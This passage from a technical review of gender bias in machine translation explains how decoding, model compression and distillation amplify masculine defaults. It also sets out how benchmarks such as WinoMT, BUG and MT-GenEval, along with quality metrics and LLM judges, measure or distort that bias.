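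Sampling avoids this amplification, but it makes translations worse. In *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation*, Roberts, Liang and colleagues (2020) found that a fully trained model scored about 14 BLEU points higher when it searched for a probable translation than when it sampled. Sampling can also produce the wrong gender despite a clear cue. If "her" in the source raises the probability of the feminine form to 0.9, sampling still gets the gender wrong one time in ten.

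Roberts and colleagues also compared sampling with beam search, which keeps several partial translations open, on pronouns in translations from German into English. Where the human translation had "she", sampling reproduced it 35% of the time and beam search 4%. For "her", the figures were 33% and 2%. Beam search also replaced these pronouns with male ones more often than sampling did, and it never replaced a male pronoun with a female one.

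These figures probably exaggerate the effect of beam search. Roberts and colleagues trained the sampling model fully but the beam-search model for only a third of one pass through the data, so that both would have the same BLEU score. After so little training, a model may have learned which pronouns are common but not how to use the German cues.

The results for fully trained models are a fairer test. In translations into English from German and French, search favoured male pronouns, which were more common in the training text. In translations into German, it favoured the feminine "sie", which is more common than "er" ("he") because it can also mean "they" or "you". Search therefore seems to favour the more frequent form, whether masculine or feminine.

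### Preferences stronger than the training text

Amplification can also arise before the system chooses a word, if the model's probabilities are more skewed than the training text. Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* with systems that translate English speech into Spanish, French and Italian. They studied words that describe the speaker, such as Italian "diventato" and "diventata" ("become"). In the training text, the masculine form's share averaged 68% to 71%, depending on the language.

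To isolate the decoder's bias, researchers replaced the encoder's output with zeros, which removed all information about the audio. One system, a Transformer, then gave masculine forms an average probability of 74% to 81%, more than their share of the training text. Systems with a different encoder, the Conformer, gave them 63% to 64%, slightly less than their share. Training therefore doesn't always amplify the skew. These probabilities may differ from those in normal use, because the decoder never receives zeros during training.

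The Transformer was more accurate than the Conformers for both genders, despite its decoder's stronger preference. When it had the audio, its output often went against that preference. Ranking the systems by the decoder's preference alone would have put them in the wrong order.

Conti and colleagues used older systems whose training text is public. Developers of recent systems rarely publish theirs, so researchers can measure the skew in the output but not how much of it is amplification. Manna and colleagues (2026) measured "Prior Bias", their term for a model's default assumption about gender, and found that further training, such as training to follow instructions, made this default less masculine. A current language model's gender preferences therefore depend on more than the gender proportions in its original training text.

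### Faster and smaller models

Developers often simplify a translation system to make it faster, and check that its BLEU score has hardly changed. Renduchintala, Diaz and colleagues (2021) examined what this does to gender in *Gender Bias Amplification During Speed-Quality Optimization in Neural Machine Translation*. They wrote short English sentences that state the person's gender, such as "That physician is a funny lady!", and translated them into Spanish and German. They tested four ways to save time:

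- greedy search, which keeps only the most probable word at each step instead of five partial translations
- average attention, in which the decoder gives equal weight to all the words it has already produced
- a shallow decoder, with fewer layers
- quantization, which stores the model's numbers with only 8 bits each

The table gives the time needed to translate a standard test set, the BLEU score on that set, and the percentage of occupations translated with the correct gender.

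| Language | System | Seconds | BLEU | Women, women's occupations | Women, men's occupations | Men, men's occupations | Men, women's occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Original | 3,663 | 33.2 | 69.4 | 41.7 | 88.2 | 48.1 |
| Spanish | Greedy search | 2,653 | 32.7 | 68.4 | 42.8 | 86.6 | 48.2 |
| Spanish | Average attention | 3,009 | 32.9 | 67.4 | 33.6 | 85.6 | 44.3 |
| Spanish | All four | 680 | 31.1 | 58.7 | 29.5 | 82.3 | 43.4 |
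| German | Original | 3,653 | 27.2 | 57.5 | 31.6 | 74.2 | 52.3 |
| German | Greedy search | 2,505 | 26.7 | 51.5 | 29.7 | 73.5 | 54.0 |
| German | Average attention | 2,600 | 27.1 | 58.0 | 23.9 | 75.3 | 47.4 |
| German | All four | 733 | 24.7 | 46.3 | 14.8 | 70.3 | 36.7 |

Greedy search changed most of the figures only slightly. This is unsurprising, since beam search also looks for the most probable translation.

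Average attention barely affected BLEU, but it lowered accuracy for women in men's occupations by about 8 points in both languages. Renduchintala and colleagues don't explain why. This may be because the decoder uses gendered words it has already produced. In "Mi hermana es médica" ("My sister is a doctor"), "hermana" is a good cue for "médica", but average attention gives it no more weight than "mi" or "es".

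Together, the four methods made the systems about five times as fast. In German, BLEU fell by 9%, while accuracy for women in men's occupations fell by more than half. Comparing these percentages is a little unfair, because most of the words behind a BLEU score don't depend on anyone's gender. But the comparison shows that a developer who looks only at BLEU could easily miss the drop in accuracy.

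The loss of accuracy also differed between the languages. In Spanish, accuracy fell by an average of 11 points for women and 5 for men, and it made almost no difference whether the occupation matched the stereotype, which looks like a stronger masculine default. In German, accuracy fell by 14 points for women and 10 for men. The difference was larger between people whose gender went against the stereotype (16 points) and those whose gender matched it (8 points), so stereotyping seems to have increased more there.

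Some of these losses may have little to do with gender. The test counts only correct forms, so a system that mistranslates "physician" as "medication" also loses accuracy. The comparison is also between a fast system and a slow one, so it doesn't show whether either is more skewed than its training text.

### How rare forms disappear

In *Lost in Translation*, Vanmassenhove, Shterionov and Way (2019) suggest that gender bias may be part of a more general problem, in which translation systems overuse common words and neglect rare ones. They trained English–French and English–Spanish systems, each on about 1.5 million sentence pairs from the European Parliament. The systems then translated the English half of their own training text. This should be the easiest test, since the systems had already seen human translations of the same sentences.

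The machine output was less varied than the human translations. In French, the human text had 2.9 different words for every 1,000 words, while the output of a Transformer, now the standard design, had 1.1. These systems stored only whole words. In *Machine Translationese*, Vanmassenhove, Shterionov and Gwilliam (2021) repeated the test with systems that could build words from smaller pieces. The Transformer's figure rose to 2.1, against 3.0 for the human text, but all nine of their measures still showed a loss of variety.

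One of the nine measures is the entropy of a word's forms,

H(ℓ) = −Σ p(f | ℓ) log p(f | ℓ),

where p(f | ℓ) is the share of form f among all uses of the dictionary word ℓ. Entropy is low when one form dominates. To illustrate the calculation, Vanmassenhove and colleagues counted the forms of French "président". Besides the Transformer, they tested an older neural design (LSTM) and a phrase-based system, which combines the translations of short phrases. The last column is calculated from their counts of the two singular forms.

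| Text | "président" | "présidente" | Feminine share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human translations | 93,774 | 1,490 | 1.56% |
| Transformer | 92,946 | 617 | 0.66% |
| Phrase-based system | 99,367 | 496 | 0.50% |
| LSTM | 95,272 | 291 | 0.30% |

The Transformer used the feminine "présidente" 59% less often than the human translators did, and the LSTM used it 80% less often. Zhao and colleagues' measure, which subtracts one share from another, gives the Transformer an amplification of only 0.009, because the masculine share rose from 98.4% to 99.3%. When a form is already rare, this measure can make a large relative drop in its use look small.

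These counts cover a single word and don't show how many of the English sentences made clear that the president was a woman. The general loss of variety doesn't measure gender bias either, since it includes synonyms, plurals and verb forms. The 2019 paper presents the connection with gender as a hypothesis, and neither paper tests it directly.

### Comparing translations with the workforce

A system's output can also be more skewed than the workforce. In *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018) tested this with sentences meaning "He/she is an engineer" and the like, covering 1,019 occupations from a US Bureau of Labor Statistics list. In April 2018 they used Google Translate to translate the sentences into English from 12 languages that don't mark gender in such sentences, including Hungarian, Turkish and Yoruba.

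"Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation: A Case Study with Google Translate" applies the standard that a translation system may reflect the inequality in society but should not exceed it. The system therefore need not produce equal numbers of "he" and "she". Google Translate failed this test, using male pronouns much more often than US employment figures would suggest, especially for jobs in science and technology.

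A skew against the workforce has two parts:

output − workforce = (output − training text) + (training text − workforce)

Amplification is only the skew that the system adds to what is already in its training text. Suppose men are 60% of doctors, 70% of the doctors in the training text and 100% of those in the translations. The share of men in the translations is 40 percentage points higher than in the workforce, but the system added only 30 of those points. The other 10 were already in the text, perhaps because newspapers quote male doctors more often. Prates and colleagues had no counts from Google's training text, so they could measure only the total gap between the translations and the workforce.

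Even training text that matched the workforce perfectly would not solve the problem. Prates and colleagues sort occupations into 22 categories. Women are the majority in nine of these, which contain 285 of the occupations. A system that always chose the more common gender in each category would write "she" for 28% of the occupations, whereas women's average share is about 37% if each occupation has the same share of women as its category.

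It is unclear which workforce is the right comparison for a sentence in Hungarian or Yoruba. In *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, Farkas and Németh (2020) compared Google's translations from Hungarian into English with employment figures for countries where each language is spoken. They also used a survey of which jobs Hungarians see as masculine or feminine. They found bias against both genders, but much more often against women.

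A sentence meant to be gender-neutral can easily contain a gender cue. One of Prates and colleagues' Hungarian examples is "Ő egy ápolónő", which Google translated as "She's a nurse". The pronoun "ő" is neutral, but the "nő" in "ápolónő" means "woman", so the translation is correct and is not evidence of a stereotype.

In its test of gender bias, *Translate With Care* (2025) reports that Google Translate used "he" 75% of the time and "she" 19%, and that GPT-4 showed a similar skew. These figures don't show how much of the skew comes from the training text and how much the models add.

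### Training on machine-translated text

A system trained on another system's translations could learn the amplified skew. Developers sometimes train models this way deliberately, in a method called distillation, to make a small "student" model imitate a larger "teacher". In the earlier example, human translators used the masculine for 70% of ambiguous doctors, and the teacher uses it for all of them. If a student is trained only on the teacher's translations, its training text contains no feminine forms for these sentences, so even sampling would rarely produce one.

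In 2021, Vamvas and Sennrich found that distilled models, which are trained on machine translations, overused the more common translation more than other models with similar BLEU scores did, including for gendered occupations. They measured this effect after only one round of such training.

If the problem is that the student is trained only on the teacher's most probable translation, training it on several should help. *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) reports that this reduced gender bias, especially when the teacher sampled its translations. The evidence is weak, however. The test covered translation from English into Swahili, Igbo and Bambara, and all the Swahili scores were between 49.2% and 52.9%, close to chance. Prates and colleagues included Swahili in their study because it doesn't mark gender in simple sentences,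 so the translations may contain little gender to measure.

In back-translation, another common use of machine-translated text, a developer training an English–French system takes French text by human writers, translates it into English by machine, and uses the result as extra training pairs. The model still learns its French from human writing. This may be why Vanmassenhove and colleagues (2019) found no consistent loss of variety in systems trained on machine-translated English and human French. Their translations of new text had a slightly higher ratio of different words to total words than those of systems trained on human text in both languages.

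Back-translation, which creates new training pairs by machine-translating text from the target language into the source language, could do harm. If the machine translates "La médica terminó su turno" as "The doctor finished his shift", the new pair links "his" to a female doctor. Enough such pairs could teach an English-to-Spanish model to ignore English pronouns.

Bias may also grow over time if machine translations accumulate on the web and later systems train on them. *ConGA* (2026) warns of this feedback loop, and *Translation and data ethics* (2026) similarly says that training on AI-generated text might cause bias, but neither measures the effect. Outside translation, *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) reports that bias increased in language models trained on AI-generated biographies. Some of these models trained repeatedly on their own output, which is a more extreme case than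 training on a mixture of human and machine text.

A simple calculation suggests what such a mixture might do. If a share m of the training text comes from a system that makes every ambiguous doctor masculine, and the rest has the human share of 70%, the new masculine share is

p = 0.7(1 − m) + m.

With m = 0.2, the masculine share rises to 76%, and with m = 0.5 to 85%. It stays at that level in later generations if m doesn't change, because the system's own output is already 100% masculine. The skew would keep growing only if machine translations made up a growing share of the text.

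Translations of ambiguous sentences would not change, since they were all masculine already, but more sentences with a feminine cue, such as "The doctor finished her shift", would be translated as masculine. At 70% masculine, the cue has to favour the feminine by more than 2.3 to 1 to overcome the preference for the masculine. The required ratio rises to 3.2 to 1 at 76% and 5.7 to 1 at 85%. Nobody appears to have tested this by training several generations of translation systems on mixed text.

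## How gender bias in translation is measured

WinoMT is one of the most widely used tests of gender bias in translation. Stanovsky and colleagues released a set of English sentences and a program that scores translations of them. The program doesn't need human translations for comparison, so researchers can easily apply it to new systems. However, it relies on a word aligner and a tagger, which both make mistakes.

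### WinoMT step by step

The sentences come from two earlier tests of coreference resolution, Winogender and WinoBias. Each contains a pronoun that refers to one of the people mentioned. In "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation", for example, "her" refers to the doctor, and the nurse's gender is left open. The pronoun is masculine in 1,826 sentences, feminine in 1,822 and neutral in 240. About half of the gendered sentences match the stereotype for the occupation, based on US labour statistics, and about half go against it.

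Scoring a system takes four steps:

1. The system translates all the sentences. Its Spanish version of the example might begin "El doctor le pidió a la enfermera".
2. An alignment program, fast_align, finds the Spanish words that correspond to "the doctor". It learns the correspondences from the system's own translations.
3. A morphological analyser, which is a tagger that labels features such as gender, reads the gender of those words. The Spanish, French and Italian tests use spaCy. For Arabic, the program just looks for the letter that marks feminine words.
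4. The program compares the result with the English pronoun. "El doctor" is masculine and "her" is feminine, so this translation is wrong. The program ignores the nurse.

Accuracy is the share of sentences with the right gender. The other two scores use F1, which for the masculine is

F1 = 2 × correct / (men in the source + masculine translations),

where "correct" is the number of men whose occupation the system put in the masculine. F1 falls if the system misses men, and also if it uses masculine forms for women. The two gaps are

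ΔG = F1(masculine) − F1(feminine)

ΔS = F1(stereotyped cases) − F1(counter-stereotyped cases).

Suppose a system translates 400 sentences, with these invented results:

| Person in the English sentence | Masculine translations | Feminine translations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 men in men's occupations | 90 | 10 |
| 100 women in women's occupations | 40 | 60 |
| 100 men in women's occupations | 70 | 30 |
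| 100 women in men's occupations | 80 | 20 |

The system is right in 90 + 60 + 70 + 20 = 240 cases, so accuracy is 60%. It produces 280 masculine translations, 160 of them correct, so masculine F1 is 320 / (200 + 280), or 66.7%. It produces 120 feminine translations, 80 of them correct, so feminine F1 is 160 / (200 + 120), or 50%. ΔG is therefore 16.7 points.

Stanovsky and colleagues don't explain how they combine the masculine and feminine F1 scores to calculate ΔS. Averaging them gives 74.4% for the first two rows and 41.3% for the last two, so ΔS is 33.1.

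Three systems that ignore the pronoun altogether show why a single score is not enough:

| System | Accuracy | ΔG | ΔS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always uses the masculine | 50% | 66.7 | 0 |
| Always follows the stereotype | 50% | 0 | 100 |
| Chooses at random | 50% | 0 | 0 |

A system that always chooses the masculine has a ΔS of zero, and for one that chooses gender at random, both gaps are zero. The gaps are therefore informative only alongside accuracy. *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* (2020) adds that large negative gaps are as undesirable as large positive ones, because they indicate a preference for feminine or counter-stereotyped translations. It also notes that WinoMT has no human translations, so BLEU can't show whether a system with good gender scores translates the rest of the sentence well.

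### The 2019 results

Stanovsky and colleagues tested four commercial systems and two research models. The scores they reported for Google Translate and Microsoft Translator are now mainly of historical interest.

| Language | Google: accuracy | Google: ΔG | Google: ΔS | Microsoft: accuracy | Microsoft: ΔG | Microsoft: ΔS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 53.1 | 23.4 | 21.3 | 47.3 | 36.8 | 23.2 |
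| French | 63.6 | 6.4 | 26.7 | 44.7 | 36.4 | 29.7 |
| Italian | 39.6 | 32.9 | 21.5 | 39.8 | 39.8 | 17.0 |
| Russian | 37.7 | 36.8 | 11.4 | 36.8 | 42.1 | 8.5 |
| Ukrainian | 38.4 | 43.6 | 10.8 | 41.3 | 46.9 | 11.8 |
| Hebrew | 53.7 | 7.9 | 37.8 | 48.1 | 14.9 | 32.9 |
| Arabic | 48.5 | 43.7 | 16.1 | 47.3 | 48.3 | 13.4 |
| German | 59.4 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 74.1 | 0.0 | 30.2 |

ΔS was positive for all six systems in every language tested, ranging from 5.3 to 47.3. ΔG was positive in every case except Microsoft's German translations. Those translations also had the highest accuracy of all, but their ΔS of 30.2 shows that the system still relied heavily on stereotypes.

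Some of the scores are suspiciously low. A system that used only masculine forms would be right in 1,826 of the 3,888 sentences, or 47%, and one that only followed stereotypes would do about as well. Neither pattern can explain an accuracy below 40% in Italian or Russian. In many of those translations, the evaluation program probably found no gender or checked the wrong word.

Stanovsky and colleagues also tested the effect of adding "pretty" before the women's occupations and "handsome" before the men's. The pronoun already showed the gender, but the adjectives raised Google's accuracy from 53.1% to 63.5% in Spanish and from 37.7% to 48.9% in Russian. *Extending Challenge Sets to Uncover Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (2021) expanded this idea to 70,686 sentences for translation into German, which combine 100 occupations with stereotyped adjectives and verbs. Adjectives may still matter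 less than occupations, which had the larger effect on the English pronoun when Farkas and Németh added adjectives to their Hungarian sentences.

### Mistakes by the aligner and the tagger

To check the program, Stanovsky and colleagues asked native speakers to mark the gender of the person in samples of 100 translations. The program agreed with them in 87% of cases on average, and in more than 85% for every system and language. The speakers agreed with each other in only 90% of cases, partly because some translations were incoherent, so not every disagreement was the program's mistake.

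Suppose, pessimistically, that the program misreads a share e = 0.13 of translations at random, taking masculine for feminine or the reverse. A system with true accuracy a then receives the score

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

A system that is right 60% of the time scores 57%, which is close enough. But one that is right 90% of the time scores only 80%, and a perfect one scores 87%. Measurement errors of this size mattered little for the systems of 2019, but they could hide much of the difference between two good systems.

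The analyser's mistakes are also systematic. Without vowel marks, the Hebrew words for a male and a female baker look the same. The French and Italian article "l'" can be masculine or feminine. Stanovsky and colleagues also list Spanish "sastre" ("tailor") and French "soldat" ("soldier") as words without a feminine form. If the analyser labels such words as masculine, correct translations about women count as errors and ΔG is too high. If it guesses from stereotypes, which Shmidman and colleagues warn their Hebrew parser might do, ΔS is too high. Bias in a tagger can therefore distort measurements of translation bias, even though the translation system doesn't use a tagger.

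Renduchintala and Williams also used an aligner and a tagger (Stanza), but separately reported the cases in which these tools found no gender. The table gives some results for a large multilingual model. The last column is calculated from the others and excludes the inconclusive cases.

| Language | Correct | Wrong | Inconclusive | Correct, if conclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 73% | 26% | 1% | 74% |
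| Spanish | 61% | 21% | 17% | 74% |
| Italian | 53% | 25% | 22% | 68% |
| Hebrew | 55% | 32% | 13% | 63% |
| Russian | 60% | 38% | 2% | 61% |
| Urdu | 44% | 37% | 19% | 54% |

Spanish is 12 points behind German in the first column and level with it in the last. Most of the inconclusive cases were mistranslations, such as "la ingeniería" ("engineering") for "the engineer", and these are not necessarily gender errors.

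This test checks only the gender of the word, so it can also count mistranslations as correct. One of the paper's examples of a correct translation is "Mi hermana es carpenteria" for "My sister is a carpenter". The last word is close to the Spanish for carpentry and should be "carpintera", a female carpenter.

### Sentences that leave no doubt

A WinoMT sentence requires the system to work out which of two people the pronoun refers to. People agree on the answer in roughly 95% of cases, but a system could link the pronoun to the wrong person for reasons unrelated to gender.

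Renduchintala and Williams wrote a small grammar that generates only sentences in which the syntax determines the person's gender, such as "My nurse is a good father" or "I am a nurse who can inspire herself". Any translation with the wrong gender is therefore an error. In most languages, the models got the gender right in only about 40% of the sentences about women.

In German and Hebrew, stereotypes also affected accuracy more for women than for men. In German, accuracy for women was 30 points lower in men's occupations than in women's, while accuracy for men was 16 points lower in women's occupations than in men's. In Hebrew, the drop was 29 points for women and zero for men. A single ΔS score would hide these differences by averaging them.

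### Tests on natural text

Both of these tests use artificial sentences, and a system may behave differently on text like its training data. In *Collecting a Large-Scale Gender Bias Dataset for Coreference Resolution and Machine Translation*, Levy, Lazar and Stanovsky (2021) searched Wikipedia and medical research papers for real sentences that link an occupation to a pronoun. They wrote 14 search patterns, partly in terms of dependency relations. One finds a noun with a relative clause whose verb has "himself" or "herself" as its object, as in "an officer who distinguished himself". The resulting dataset, BUG, has 108,419 sentences averaging 31 words, compared with 14 in WinoMT.

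Human annotators judged 85% of a sample of about 1,700 sentences to have the right gender label. In most of the errors that Levy and colleagues analysed, the pronoun referred to someone other than the person labelled. One sentence says that a warship's captain "ordered her crew to abandon ship", where "her" may well mean the ship. A system that translated "captain" as masculine here would be marked wrong, even though the translation is reasonable.

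Levy and colleagues translated BUG into eight languages with three open models and scored the results with the WinoMT tools. ΔG and ΔS were positive for all 24 combinations of model and language. ΔS was larger in sentences with several pronouns, a difference that artificial tests with one pronoun per sentence could not have revealed.

In BUG, 76% of the pronouns are masculine, so a system that used only masculine forms would score about 76%. Accuracy ranged from 55.8% to 85.0%, and only five of the 24 scores were higher than that baseline. The imbalance makes it misleading to compare these scores with the much lower 2019 results on WinoMT. Levy and colleagues also published a balanced subset of 25,844 sentences, which avoids this problem.

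To balance *MT-GenEval* by gender, Currey, Nădejde and colleagues (2022) took sentences from Wikipedia and had annotators write a second version of each with the gender reversed. In one pair, "dour nuns" became "dour monks". One annotator changed "nurse" to "male nurse", although the instructions prohibited this. Professional translators then translated both versions into eight languages, making the two translations differ only where the gender required it.

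The scoring needs neither an aligner nor a tagger. It takes the words that occur only in the translation with the wrong gender, and marks a system's output as wrong if it contains any of them:

wrong if (W_wrong \ W_right) ∩ W_output ≠ ∅

One measure counts a translation as wrong if it contains any word that appears in a wrong-gender reference translation but not in the correct one. For "The doctor finished her shift", the correct reference could be "La médica terminó su turno" and the wrong one "El médico terminó su turno", so the words to check for are "el" and "médico". "El doctor acabó su turno" counts as wrong because it contains "el". "Un doctor acabó su turno" is also masculine but counts as correct because it contains neither word. An empty translation would also count as correct. Currey and colleagues acknowledge the problem with synonyms. When they compared the rule with human judgements,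 its F-score ranged from 0.80 for Hindi to 0.89 for Spanish.

For these reversed pairs, a system earns credit only if it gets both versions right. A system that always uses the masculine therefore scores zero instead of 50%, and one that chooses at random scores about 25%.

Another part of *MT-GenEval* contains 1,100 sentences whose gender is clear only from an earlier sentence. Human judges rated three commercial systems on a sample of these and judged the gender correct in 50.5% to 61.3% of cases, depending on the language, which is little better than chance. The judges were not fully reliable. For French, Hindi and Russian, they disagreed so often about correct human translations that Currey and colleagues used only the ratings of the judge who accepted more of them.

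A research model that translated sentences one at a time scored 66.7% on this part in German, and one trained to use context scored 73.6%. The improvement suggests that the test measures the use of context. A score of 66.7% is surprisingly high for a model that couldn't see the cue. Currey and colleagues suggest that other words in the sentence hint at the person's gender, but the lenient scoring may also have helped.

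*MT-GenEval* can also show whether gender affects the quality of the whole translation. The commercial systems' BLEU scores were on average 9.6 points higher for the masculine versions than for the feminine ones. Part of this gap must come from the gendered words, since each wrong article or noun also spoils the longer word sequences that BLEU counts. But a German speaker who inspected the sentences with the largest gaps in either direction found that the translations also differed in words that don't mark gender. One research model translated a sentence about wanting one's father back as "I wanted my father", which is partly correct, but translated the version about a mother as "I took care of my mother". Because the speaker inspected only the sentences with the largest gaps, it is unclear how much of the average gap such differences explain.

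*MuST-SHE*, a test based on TED talks, also uses natural sentences. In some of them, only the speaker's identity shows which gender is correct.

### Comparing the model's probabilities

Researchers can also give the model two finished translations that differ only in gender, and check whether it assigns a higher probability to the right one:

log p(y_right | x) > log p(y_wrong | x)

Comparing the probabilities of two translations avoids alignment, tagging and synonyms, but it requires access to the model's probabilities, which commercial systems may not provide. It also compares translations that the model might not produce. Suppose a model gives "La médica terminó su turno" a probability of 0.02 and "El médico terminó su turno" 0.01. The model passes the test because the feminine version is more probable, but if it gives "El doctor terminó su turno" 0.05, users will see a masculine translation.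 This may be why Currey and colleagues found that such comparisons agreed less well with human judgements than their word-matching rule did.

Probabilities are more useful for measuring how sure a model is. Ideally, a model would be confident about a mechanic's gender when the sentence contains "she", and unsure when it contains "they". If p is the probability of the masculine form and only two forms are possible, the uncertainty is

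H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

If a model gives the masculine form probability p and the feminine form 1 − p, the entropy is 1 bit when p = 0.5 and 0.19 bits when p = 0.97. A model with p = 0.97 for a mechanic in an ambiguous sentence is more certain than the source justifies, but a single masculine translation would not reveal this. *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (2025) proposes bias measures of this kind and tests them on both ambiguous and unambiguous sentences. It also records other cues, such as which person was mentioned last, because a model that always links a pronoun to the nearest noun can make errors that look like gender bias.

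### Quality scores with their own gender bias

Developers mostly rely on general quality scores. In *FairTranslate* (2025), a test of four language models on English–French translation, scores on both BLEU and the neural metric COMET were highest for sentences about men and lowest for sentences with inclusive language. These results could mean that the models translate inclusive sentences worse, that the metrics undervalue good inclusive translations, or both.

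Researchers can test whether a metric is gender-biased by having it score translations that are known to be equally good. In *Watching the Watchers*, Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues (2024) did this for quality estimation, which scores a translation against the source text, without a human translation for comparison. They tested seven neural metrics and four language models that were prompted to give a score. Professionals wrote the translations, in pairs that differed only in gender.

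When the English text did not specify gender, most metrics scored the masculine translation significantly higher in most languages. They also tended to score gendered translations above gender-neutral ones.

For sentences that made the gender clear, Zaranis and colleagues counted how often each metric failed to give the higher score to the translation with the correct gender. The table gives the error rate and the ratio of errors for women to errors for men, averaged over eight languages.

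| Metric | Error rate | Errors for women ÷ errors for men |
|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi 22 | 11% | 1.70 |
| CometKiwi 23 XXL | 7% | 0.87 |
| xCOMET XL | 10% | 1.81 |
| MetricX 23 XL | 12% | 1.19 |
| MetricX 23 L | 31% | 1.25 |
| GPT-4o | 16% | 1.15 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 31% | 1.16 |
| Mistral 7B | 74% | 1.13 |

Mistral's ratio is close to 1 because it fails so often for both genders, not because it is fair.

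The gender gap can grow even as a metric becomes more accurate. When the cue to a person's gender was in the previous sentence, CometKiwi 22 had an error rate of 28% if it received that sentence only in English, and 19% if it also received a translation. But the ratio of the error rate for women to the rate for men rose from 0.84 to 6.68. If the averages are roughly representative, the error rate fell from about 30% to 5% for men and rose from about 26% to 33% for women. Zaranis and colleagues suspect that the machine translation of the previous sentence introduced masculine forms.

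Newer metrics still favour masculine translations. In *FairQE*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) divided the score of the feminine translation of each gender-ambiguous sentence by that of the masculine one. The ratio was below 1 for all five existing metrics in all six languages, ranging from 0.903 (COMETKiwi 23 XL in French) to 0.999 (MetricX 24 XL in Hindi). Neutral translations also scored below gendered ones in all three languages tested. Some metrics favoured the wrong gender even when the source made the gender clear. MetricX 24 L favoured the correct version in only 34% of Arabic cases, compared with 94% for a larger version of the same metric.

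A difference of 1% or 2% can matter because developers use these scores to filter training text. With a typical cut-off of 0.8, CometKiwi 23 XXL would keep 75% of the masculine Italian translations in Zaranis and colleagues' test but only 63% of the equally good feminine ones. A collection with equal numbers of each would become 54% masculine after filtering.

Developers also use the scores to choose among candidate translations. The effect on gender was small when Zaranis and colleagues tested this by having a translation model produce 50 candidates for each ambiguous sentence. With ordinary greedy search, the gap between masculine and feminine matches was 45.7. Choosing the candidate with the best CometKiwi 22 score widened it to 46.8, while using CometKiwi 23 XXL narrowed it to 43.5, even though the XXL version had shown the stronger preference for masculine forms in the paired test. A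 metric's bias on matched pairs evidently doesn't predict its effect on candidates that differ in many other ways.

Jang and colleagues try to correct the scores. Their system uses a language model to find gender cues and write versions of the translation in other genders, and then has an existing metric score every version. A measure B of bias increases with the spread of these scores when the gender is open, and with any preference for the wrong gender when it is not. The final score is

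q = w × q_LLM + (1 − w) × q_metric, where w = B / (1 + B).

If the scores for the versions of an ambiguous sentence differ by 0.1, B is 0.5 and the language model's judgement gets a third of the weight. With COMETKiwi 22 as the metric, accuracy in Hindi rose from 55.3% to 74.0%, and the feminine-to-masculine ratio in Spanish rose from 0.983 to 0.995. Spanish neutral translations hardly benefited, with a ratio of 0.969 before and after.

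Tests of metrics can also be faulty. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026) criticise GAMBIT+, which uses pairs of translations written by a language model to test quality estimation in 11 languages. Icelandic generally uses masculine nouns for occupations whatever the person's gender. Of 394 occupational nouns in an earlier study, 381 were masculine and eight feminine. The language model therefore invented feminine words, and in one case it invented a noun and added "(fem.)" to make the feminine version. A low score for such words may be justified. Ingimundarson and colleagues did not count the faulty pairs, so it is unclear how much they affect the Icelandic result.

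### Language models as judges

Asking a language model for an overall score is a poor way to detect gender errors. In Zaranis and colleagues' test, GPT-4o failed to prefer the correct translation in 44% of cases when the gender cue was in the previous sentence. Ties counted as failures and made up 38% of all cases, so it preferred the wrong translation in only about 6%. Mistral 7B gave tied scores in 85% of cases. The models tended to use a few round scores, such as 90 or 95, which are too coarse to reflect one wrong ending. For the same reason, a model that gives equal scores to masculine and feminine translations of an ambiguous sentence may not be detecting the difference.

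Models judge translations better when they are asked specific questions. *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (2025) asked models to mark each mention of a person in a translation and then label the whole translation as gendered or neutral. A translation counted as neutral only if every mention of a person was neutral. On 1,000 translations with human labels, GPT-4o was right 92% of the time and the open model Qwen2.5-72B 85%. GPT-4o's accuracy was 96% in Spanish, but 89% in German and Greek. This task is easier than deciding which gender is right, since the judge doesn't have to work out who a pronoun refers to. A judge with an 8% error rate also can't reliably rank two translation systems whose scores differ by a couple of points.

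### When the source gives no gender

"The doctor has arrived" does not state the doctor's gender, so more accurate tools would not settle which translation is right. *MT-GenEval* avoids this problem by including only people whose gender is clear from the text. In *GATE*, Rarrick, Naik and colleagues provide alternative translations for ambiguous sentences instead of a single answer.

In *Assumed Identities*, Menis Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues (2025) introduce GRAPE, which evaluates a system's translations of gender-ambiguous sentences together instead of one by one. Any such measure needs an ideal distribution to compare the translations with, as Shah and colleagues' measure does. *ConGA* compares how often systems translate people of ambiguous gender as masculine and as feminine. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026) compares the genders in translations from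 Basque with the gender makeup of the local workforce.

Farkas and Németh found that Google's translations from Hungarian were closer to people's perceptions of occupations than to employment statistics, so the same output looks more biased when compared with the employment statistics. Correlation can also miss bias, because if a system halved women's share in every occupation, its output would still correlate perfectly with their actual shares in the workforce.

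A standard for the overall pattern can also conflict with accuracy for individuals. Suppose 60% of doctors are men and the text gives no clue to anyone's gender:

| Rule for ambiguous doctors | Right overall | Women given the wrong gender |
|---|---|---|
| Always masculine | 60% | 100% |
| Masculine 60% of the time, at random | 52% | 60% |
| Masculine 50% of the time, at random | 50% | 50% |

If most doctors are men, always using the masculine form produces the fewest errors, but every error misgenders a woman. Using masculine and feminine forms in proportion to the workforce makes the overall totals accurate, but it misgenders more people, and each doctor's gender in the translation is still a guess.

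Zaranis and colleagues hold that when the source is ambiguous about gender, a good metric should score a neutral translation higher than a gendered one, or at least as high, because the neutral translation avoids guessing. This is reasonable if the neutral wording is as natural and precise as the gendered wording, as it was meant to be in the professional translations they used. When a system has to replace "the doctor" with a clumsy phrase such as "the person providing medical care", readers may disagree about whether the added fidelity justifies the worse style.

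## How translation by large language models compares with earlier systems

A large language model learns to continue text, and translation is one of many tasks it can do on request. Most such models have only a decoder, which processes the request, the source sentence and the translation as a single sequence:

yₜ₊₁ = decoder(prompt, x₁, …, xₙ, y₁, …, yₜ)

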